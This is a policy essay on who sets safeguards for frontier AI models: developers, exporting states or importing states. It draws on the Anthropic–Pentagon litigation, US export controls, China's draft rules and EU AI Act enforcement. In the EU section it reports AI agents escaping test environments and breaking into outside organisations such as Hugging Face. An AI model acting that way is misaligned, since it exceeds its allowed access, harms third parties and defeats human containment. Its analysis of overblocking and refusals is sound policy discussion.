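American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until 2026 the Pentagon had not treated Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all the limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also identifies these as the two points in dispute.

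Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, which a developer can know from testing. Part of its objection to surveillance was that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. That may well be right, but it is a view about what the law should be, and training a model gives a company no special authority on that question.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

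In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with Claude after delivery. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

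The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no malicious intent, and that Hegseth could reasonably worry about deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

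The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations, so the concern about refusals does not depend on whether the company can interfere with a running model. On this reading, a refusal trained in good faith can still count as a supply-chain risk.

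Both cases may still be open. The California court issued a permanent injunction against the first designation, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there. The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major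 cases since 2018.

Anthropic has kept its two limits throughout, refusing to lower its minimum even for its most powerful customer, which supports the fourth premise. But the refusal was expensive, and smaller companies might not be able to afford one. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting Anthropic in which seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

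The court record gives less support to the third premise, that the developer answers for misuse. Once the Pentagon has Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The company's two limits exist only in the contract, so it might never find out if an officer ignored them.

OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in this way. Its own cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon makes its limits easier to enforce, but requires the customer to accept a continuing American presence in its systems. That is harder for a foreign defence ministry to accept than for the Pentagon. To enforce its rules abroad, a developer must keep the kind of access that importing states have most reason to refuse.

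### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft had that access in 2025, although the dispute concerned cloud storage and AI services rather than a frontier model's refusals. On 6 August, the *Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. The unit had stored recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

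Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this rule in every country. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

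This is a better example of a single minimum than either company's dealings with the Pentagon, because the rule protected foreigners as well as the supplier's own citizens. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no vote in Israel's decision and no part in the contract. If only the customer's government had set the rules, nobody involved would have had a reason to represent their interests.

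The case also shows how little a supplier may know about what its customers are doing. Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, and later learned of the surveillance from journalists. It then searched its own business records but did not look at the stored data, out of respect for the customer's privacy. Many governments insist that a developer promise not to read their files, and a developer that made this promise would face the same difficulty.

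The decision may not have ended the surveillance either, because Microsoft could withdraw its own help but could not stop another supplier from replacing it. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud.

### Companies have no mandate

Hegseth objected to Anthropic's limits, saying that the president and the American people should decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military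 uses, because commanders cannot be certain what it will do.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An army would not want to depend on such a call. However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

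Anthropic replies that it was declining to sell something, which is different from governing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. This is a good answer when the customer has other suppliers, and Hegseth himself said he had many. It is a weaker answer to a country that depends on a few American companies with similar rules. If they all refuse the same request, the refusal affects that country much like a law it had no part in making.

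OpenAI concedes in its July principles that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". It says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law should make the hard trade-offs over force and privacy. It also offers to help courts, auditors and legislators understand the technology well enough to supervise it.

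But under these principles OpenAI judges which governments meet that description, and so which are legitimate enough to use AI, even though it disclaims any mandate to decide how they use it. It will consider a country's democratic governance, respect for human rights and quality of oversight. It acknowledges that some important US allies may not fit neatly into a democratic framework, and that strategic alignment may count in their favour without settling the matter.

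OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which decisions on individual cases gradually make the rules clearer. Courts, though, normally publish their judgments so that later parties can rely on them. OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, so a foreign ministry that it turns down may be unable to find out whether OpenAI treated a similar ministry better.

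These replies are mainly about governments, but safeguards also affect people such as a nurse whose question the classifier blocks and a villager whom a drone operator is watching. OpenAI comes closest to addressing these people's interests through consultation. It says it refines its Model Spec using what its teams hear from people around the world, and in 2025 it expressed interest in "global democratic input". Consultation may improve the rules, but it doesn't let the people consulted change a rule that the company wants to keep.

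### The rules yield to the home government

A developer can also set its minimum safeguards only as independently as its home government allows. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling the United States its "home jurisdiction" and saying that American law and institutions are the most immediate framework in which it operates.

OpenAI replies that its duty is to all of humanity, so its interests are broader than those of any one government. Another reason it gives for working closely with Washington is that the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not. An ally that shares this fear may find the reply persuasive. The reply is less persuasive to a country whose interests conflict with America's, and OpenAI does not say what it would do if its duty to humanity required it to disobey Washington.

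Anthropic can point to its refusal of the Pentagon and its lawsuit, but a few months later it obeyed the export-control directive at once. The government was mainly a customer in February, so Anthropic could turn it away, but in June it was acting as a regulator, and Anthropic could only comply or ask a court for relief. A developer can set stricter rules than its home government would like while that government is only a buyer, but the government makes the decision once it issues a binding order.

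Such an order could loosen safeguards as well as cut off access. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. He chose the designations instead, so neither court had to decide whether the government could force a developer to remove its restrictions.

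## The case for the exporting state

The case for letting the exporting government overrule a developer starts with what the newest models can do. They can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits for them and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help, according to a briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The United States already requires licences for exporting some hacking tools. If a company needs a licence to sell such a tool to a foreign intelligence service, it would be odd if it didn't need one to rent out a model that builds new ones on request.

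The exporting state may also know things that the developer can't. Suppose a consultancy in a neutral country applies for Mythos 5 and passes Anthropic's checks. An American intelligence agency may know that the consultancy works for a hostile army but be unable to tell Anthropic how it knows. The US government can then order Anthropic to refuse. Germany might be the target of an attack that uses the model, but it has no legal power to stop an American developer from serving the attacker.

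Deciding which foreign states receive an offensive tool is also foreign policy, which democracies normally leave to elected governments. Some developers want the state involved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June for more government regulation to block unsafe public releases of models like Mythos (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) fiercely criticizes the administration's methods, but accepts that the administration's action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

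This is a good argument for letting the exporting state veto supply, but a much weaker one for letting it set every safeguard. Setting a classifier's threshold means weighing the attacks it could prevent against the harmless requests it would block. Washington has strong reason to count attacks on American hospitals but little reason to count harmless questions blocked in a Kenyan hospital.

The June suspension also gives limited support to the claim that the exporting state has superior intelligence, because the warning came from researchers at Amazon, as far as the public record shows. A state can stop only its own suppliers, and doing so achieves less if a Chinese model can do the same work, as Anthropic's tests suggested in that case.

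### How export controls reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. An export can also happen within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, American law generally treats that as an export to France. The June directive applied the same idea to foreigners living in the United States.

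BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, so a company can look up its product and destination to learn whether it needs a licence. The Biden administration did this for AI models in January 2025. Its rule used a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts.

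BIS can move faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular product. It sent Nvidia such letters about chip sales to China. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees the recent interventions in AI as consistent with BIS's growing use of these letters. The June directive was similar in that it applied to one company, Anthropic, and two named models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A published rule would have been slower, but foreign customers could have read it and prepared.

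The law may not stretch this far. A user of a hosted model receives its answers but never the software, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Politico reported on 18 June that the restrictions might be illegal. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the episode left the government's power over hosted models largely untested.

### Review before release is still voluntary

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the directive. The order's system of government previews is legally voluntary. In a clause that the Center for American Progress quotes, the order says that its section on new models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also conclude that the order encourages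 early access without requiring it. Lawyers and commentators have nonetheless described the system as anything from a voluntary partnership to a licensing regime.

For the preview, the National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials use the benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", those that may pose heightened cyber risks. The developer of a covered model may then give the government up to 30 days with it before other trusted partners get access. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the consultations.

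The administration finished a detailed testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Those governments can't check in a published document whether their access depends on the American review.

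Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, which calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. His best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had a restricted launch in June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the restriction but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

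The review is voluntary in law, but the possibility of export controls puts pressure on developers to take part. A company that had just seen Anthropic receive a binding order would probably find a request for review hard to refuse. Cooperating does not guarantee that a company will avoid such an order, however, because Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and received one anyway.

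On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing, but it gives foreign governments no part in the auditing. On 3 December, the two sides agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. One stated purpose of the accord is to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which could also protect foreigners.

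Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. For now it can only make recommendations, which are due within 120 days, around the beginning of February. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton has called for the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

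Congress could make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that two House members introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

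| US measure | Date in 2026 | Does it bind developers? | Consequence for foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | No | US agencies may see a model up to 30 days before other partners |
| Directive to Anthropic | 12 June | Yes, until 30 June | No access to two models without a licence |
| Testing framework | August | No | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| White House accord | 29 September | No | Possible indirect benefit from better internal controls |
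| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Only if it becomes law | An NSA review would precede release |

### The government also wants to sell

The U.S. Commerce Department is trying to get other countries to buy American AI. Under its American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages that combine hardware, models, cybersecurity and applications. Approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's leadership in AI depends on being able to export it to allies.

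The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). For the last 18 days of the application period, which ran from 1 April to 30 June, the department was collecting proposals to sell American AI abroad while barring foreigners from two of the best American models. Kerry argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the embargo badly damaged the export campaign. By August, the programme was still in its inception phase, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

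Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had warned in April that the programme might fail if it ignored the demand for AI sovereignty, which means a state's ability to decide how AI is used on its territory and to carry out those decisions. Their paper, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), quotes the administration's position that real sovereignty "means owning and using best in class technology". They reply that foreign governments would rather define sovereignty themselves. Britain's AI minister, for instance, has described it as having enough strategic leverage to ensure access.

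Scanlon and Chilukuri want the programme to make four commitments:

- **Security.** Washington should help pay for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden even from the company running the cloud.
- **Resilience.** It should persuade buyers to keep backups abroad. Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where local rules had limited the use of foreign backups.
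- **Openness.** The packages should include American open-weight models that have passed tests for dangerous capabilities.
- **Partnership.** Local companies should have a real role. The Californian firm MeetKai, for example, worked through the state telecoms company in Honduras.

Only the third commitment would change who controls the safeguards, because a buyer could retrain an open-weight model. Scanlon and Chilukuri would still reserve frontier capabilities for closed models sold to trusted markets, so a buyer would have to give up some capability to gain control.

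They also treated foreign fears of an American "kill switch" as possibly overblown. Two months later, the Commerce Department caused a worldwide shutdown with a letter rather than a hidden switch. Another CNAS article, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), had already noted that partners may choose how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, while the underlying chips, models and cloud remain American or under American control.

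### What arms buyers accept

Supporters of the exporting state can point out that governments already accept foreign limits on sensitive purchases. A state that buys American weapons generally agrees to use them only for permitted purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. American officials may check that it keeps these promises.

Such limits can be inconvenient years later. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun. Germany had agreed to the restriction when it bought the ammunition, so it had to look for another supplier. A country that accepts such limits on ammunition could reasonably accept them on an AI model that can break into networks.

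But Switzerland could not disable shells already in a German depot. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can change the safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, including on its government's orders. The buyer may learn of a new safeguard only when requests start to fail. Modern weapons are also becoming more dependent on their suppliers. The F-35 fighter, for example, needs American software updates and spare parts. It could presumably fly for some time without updates, though, whereas Fable 5 stopped almost immediately.

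Safeguards also differ from the conditions of an arms sale in whether the buyer can break them, which matters most in an emergency. A buyer under attack can break the conditions of a sale and face the diplomatic consequences later, but a safeguard prevents the use itself. If a classifier mistakes a defender's work for an attack, the defender can't override it.

Downloaded weights resemble weapons more closely because the buyer takes possession, but they are much harder to control. Inspectors can count missiles in a warehouse, but anyone who has a file of weights can copy it, and further training can remove its safeguards without leaving any trace the exporter could see. The arms comparison is therefore a better argument for conditions agreed before a sale than for changes the exporting state imposes later.

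### China as an exporting state

Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. But a Chinese company that trains one model for every market may build the same restrictions into the weights that foreigners download, so a school in another country can end up with a chatbot that avoids the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

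A user with a model's weights can retrain it to reduce censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

An exporting state's claim to set safeguards has to rest on danger to others, and it weakens as the danger gets smaller. If legal authority over the developer were enough, Beijing could decide what a Chinese model tells pupils in a foreign school about Tiananmen. Few people outside China would accept that. The security argument doesn't cover this case, because an accurate history lesson doesn't help anyone attack a power grid.

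China also moved towards security controls on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Of these, 23 concern AI. As ChinaTalk explains, the draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests:

- training computation of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October;
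- at least two trillion parameters, a size that four Chinese models had reached, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The last test is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking and different rankings often disagree. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

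The Chinese government justified the controls in terms an American official could have used. It said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It also called the revision routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

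In practice, the two countries' controls are almost opposites. The US directive stopped foreigners from using a hosted service, while China's draft leaves such services alone, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes, and restricts the transfer of the technology behind them. Under the draft, a foreign ministry could keep sending requests to a new Chinese model but would need Beijing's permission to run it on its own servers.

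Strict licensing would therefore move the choice of safeguards back towards the Chinese developer and its government, but it is not yet clear how strict the licensing will be. The draft does not cover material that is already public, and Beijing promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Deployments abroad on infrastructure owned by the Chinese provider could also qualify for an automatic licence.

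American legislators are less willing to accept an exporting state's judgement when their own government is the customer. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, whatever safeguards Beijing or the developer had approved.

### Leverage over customers

A state that controls a dangerous export can also use that control for other purposes. The America First Policy Institute supports the export programme, and its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* (2026) lists "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation" among the diplomatic help that may come with the programme. The United States could then raise a country's draft AI law when that country asked for access to an American model.

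The US government's public reply is that partners gain sovereignty by using the best technology, which doesn't address the worry that it could use access as leverage. Its conduct in June is a better defence. It refused access to allies and rivals alike, and the main published accounts do not describe it asking Britain or the EU for concessions in return for access. This suggests it was acting on security grounds, or perhaps out of hostility to Anthropic, rather than seeking a trade advantage. It does not show what a later administration would do with the same power.

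The exporting state's own use of AI makes the security argument harder for foreigners to accept. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the US government wants AI for all lawful government purposes, including warfare, while it curtails access abroad. A state can consistently hold that a dangerous tool is safer with its own army than with a foreign one, but foreign governments have no reason to agree.

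### Decisions without published rules

The complaint about unpredictability has more evidence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired experts. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A hospital or bank abroad therefore can't tell which model it might lose next, or for how long.

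The administration replies that its review is voluntary and balances security against American leadership in AI. Clayton says he wants candid talks with companies to keep the government informed without "holding people back". The summer's restrictions were short. OpenAI had approval for a broad launch 12 days after its limited one.

The exporting state also has a sound reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or whether allies can appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and give the courts a role whenever the executive restricts a model. That would protect American companies first, though foreign customers could at least read the rules.

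### Customers who go elsewhere

RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that American restrictions could hand sales to Chinese developers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Supporters of tighter controls can accept this and still value the extra time, since defenders can use it to repair the flaws that a new model finds. But the harm from losing a customer lasts longer, and the loss also reduces Washington's influence over safeguards, because the customer no longer uses a model that Washington can restrict.

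The export programme is Washington's main answer to this objection, and China's draft controls may now strengthen that answer. A government that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one still depends on an exporting state. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, compares China's open-weight models to the subsidised telecoms equipment China once sold abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its telecoms network.

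The comparison is closer for future models than for those already released. Beijing's draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so a ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running it with whatever safeguards it chooses. Anthropic doesn't sell Fable 5 on those terms, with or without an American export licence.

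## The case for the importing state

Neither the developer nor the exporting state is accountable to the people who live with an imported model's safeguards. Suppose a Danish benefits office uses an American model to answer claimants' questions, and the model refuses to answer some of them. A claimant can complain to the Danish ombudsman, sue in a Danish court and vote against the minister, but has no vote in an American election or on the developer's board. A developer setting a classifier's threshold trades missed attacks against blocked harmless requests, and residents of the importing state bear much of the harm from both. Their own government is the only one of the three parties they can vote out for getting that tradeoff wrong.

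Foreign products must already comply with local law. German cars sold in Japan must meet Japanese safety rules, and a medicine approved in the United States still needs separate approval in Europe. Each country chooses how much risk to accept in its own hospitals, even if American regulators are excellent.

A country's defenders may also need functions that a foreign developer blocks. Fable 5.1, for example, won't write code that exploits a vulnerability. A defender with a hundred known flaws often needs working exploits to find out which ones an attacker could use, and so which to repair first. The agency that protects a country's power grid knows what equipment the grid runs on and how long a repair can wait, which a developer in California usually doesn't know.

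### Stricter safeguards and looser ones

An importing state may want stricter safeguards than the developer's, such as a rule against chatbots discussing suicide methods with teenagers, or looser ones, such as an exemption that lets its cyber agency use the model to write exploits.

An importing state needs only power over its own market to get stricter safeguards. When its officials use a model, it can add its own instructions to the model or put a filter in front of it. For everyone else, it can pass a law requiring the safeguards and fine developers who break it. If a developer still refuses, the state can ban the model, though it then loses access to it. Some residents will get round the ban, and copies of open-weight models will stay on people's computers, but the state will still get most of the protection it wanted because most people will stop using the model.

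An importing state can't get looser safeguards by banning a model. If India banned Fable 5.1 for refusing to write exploits, its cyber agency would have neither the exploits nor the model. The developer has to agree to loosen the safeguard, and so does the exporting state if it controls the export. The importing state can do without their agreement only if it has the weights and removes the safeguard itself.

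Drug regulators have the same limits. They can demand a stronger warning or keep a drug off the market, but they can't normally make a company sell it. If a drug is patented, a government can at least license a local factory to make copies, since the patent discloses the invention. It can't do the same with a closed model because the weights are secret.

Market power gives a large importing state a little leverage to bargain for looser safeguards. A state can also loosen a safeguard through a rule meant to protect people. If a privacy regulator forbade Anthropic to keep traffic records, for example, the company would have to either serve the country with weaker monitoring or leave. But Anthropic would still make that choice, unless Washington made it by imposing export controls again.

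### What the EU can order

The EU regulates its single market much as a state would, though it isn't one. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the EU's new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Act grants these powers and covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out in *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026) that an American headquarters does not put a company outside European jurisdiction.

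The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them through its AI Office only from 2 August 2026.

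| Power | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | Several rounds since August |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | None |
| Corrective measures | Request that the developer comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk | None |
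| Market restriction | Have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mentioned as a possibility in September |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

If the European Commission suspected that Fable 5.1's biology classifier let too much through, it could use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for its risk assessment and test results. If those didn't settle the matter, Article 92 would let the Commission test the model and request access to the source code. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also lead to a test. If the test raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could request a stricter classifier under Article 93. Anthropic could offer to tighten the classifier before the Commission made that request, and the Commission could make the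 promise legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by making commitments.

The Commission can use these powers only to demand more caution. The three articles let it require a developer to reduce a risk, but not to block fewer harmless requests or admit ENISA to a trusted tier. They provide access to a model only for evaluation, so the Commission couldn't use them to give the EU's network defenders a tool for daily work.

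### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. According to Mondaq, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests, which has little to do with safeguards, to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

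By September, the European Commission was talking about stronger measures. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss such losses of control.

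The Commission then questioned the two companies, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

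The case may fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore doesn't cover the escapes. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still breach the Act's requirement that developers of the most advanced models assess risk. Either way, the dispute is about how companies contain their models during tests, so it won't settle whether the Commission can change what a model refuses to do for users in the EU. No public case yet shows the Commission doing so under the Act.

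The AI Office also has limited staff for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Procedural rules for evaluations have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models.

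The exporting state can also deter enforcement by threatening retaliation. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An importing state with the legal power to demand a safeguard may still hesitate to use it for fear of tariffs.

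### When the developer would rather leave

A developer that dislikes an importing state's rules can keep its model out of the country. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. This protected Europeans from any risks the model posed, but it also prevented them from using it.

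A developer's decision to stay in a market depends largely on what the market is worth compared with the cost of complying with its rules. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. A small state has less to offer, and its threat to ban a model becomes less credible once its own ministries rely on that model.

Smaller markets can still get results when their demands cost the company little to meet. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access within weeks after X promised or added safeguards. The two bans were not the only pressure on X, since other governments were acting too. The European Commission, for example, opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act that month, according to Help Net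 Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects users in Korea. Developers of systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Korea's law is binding, but the fine alone is unlikely to change how a frontier developer sets a classifier.

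### What governments have asked for in cyber defence

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made one of the broadest requests for looser safeguards. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, five days after the US directive, he said that all democratic countries should have access to AI models that can protect their critical information infrastructure and help them deal with cyber threats. He argued that cyberspace is a global public good, according to his office's website (PMINDIA, 2026). He still wanted safeguards, calling for AI that is safe by design and for common standards and testing frameworks.

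Strictly speaking, Modi asked for access, but access to Mythos 5 also brings looser safeguards than the public has.

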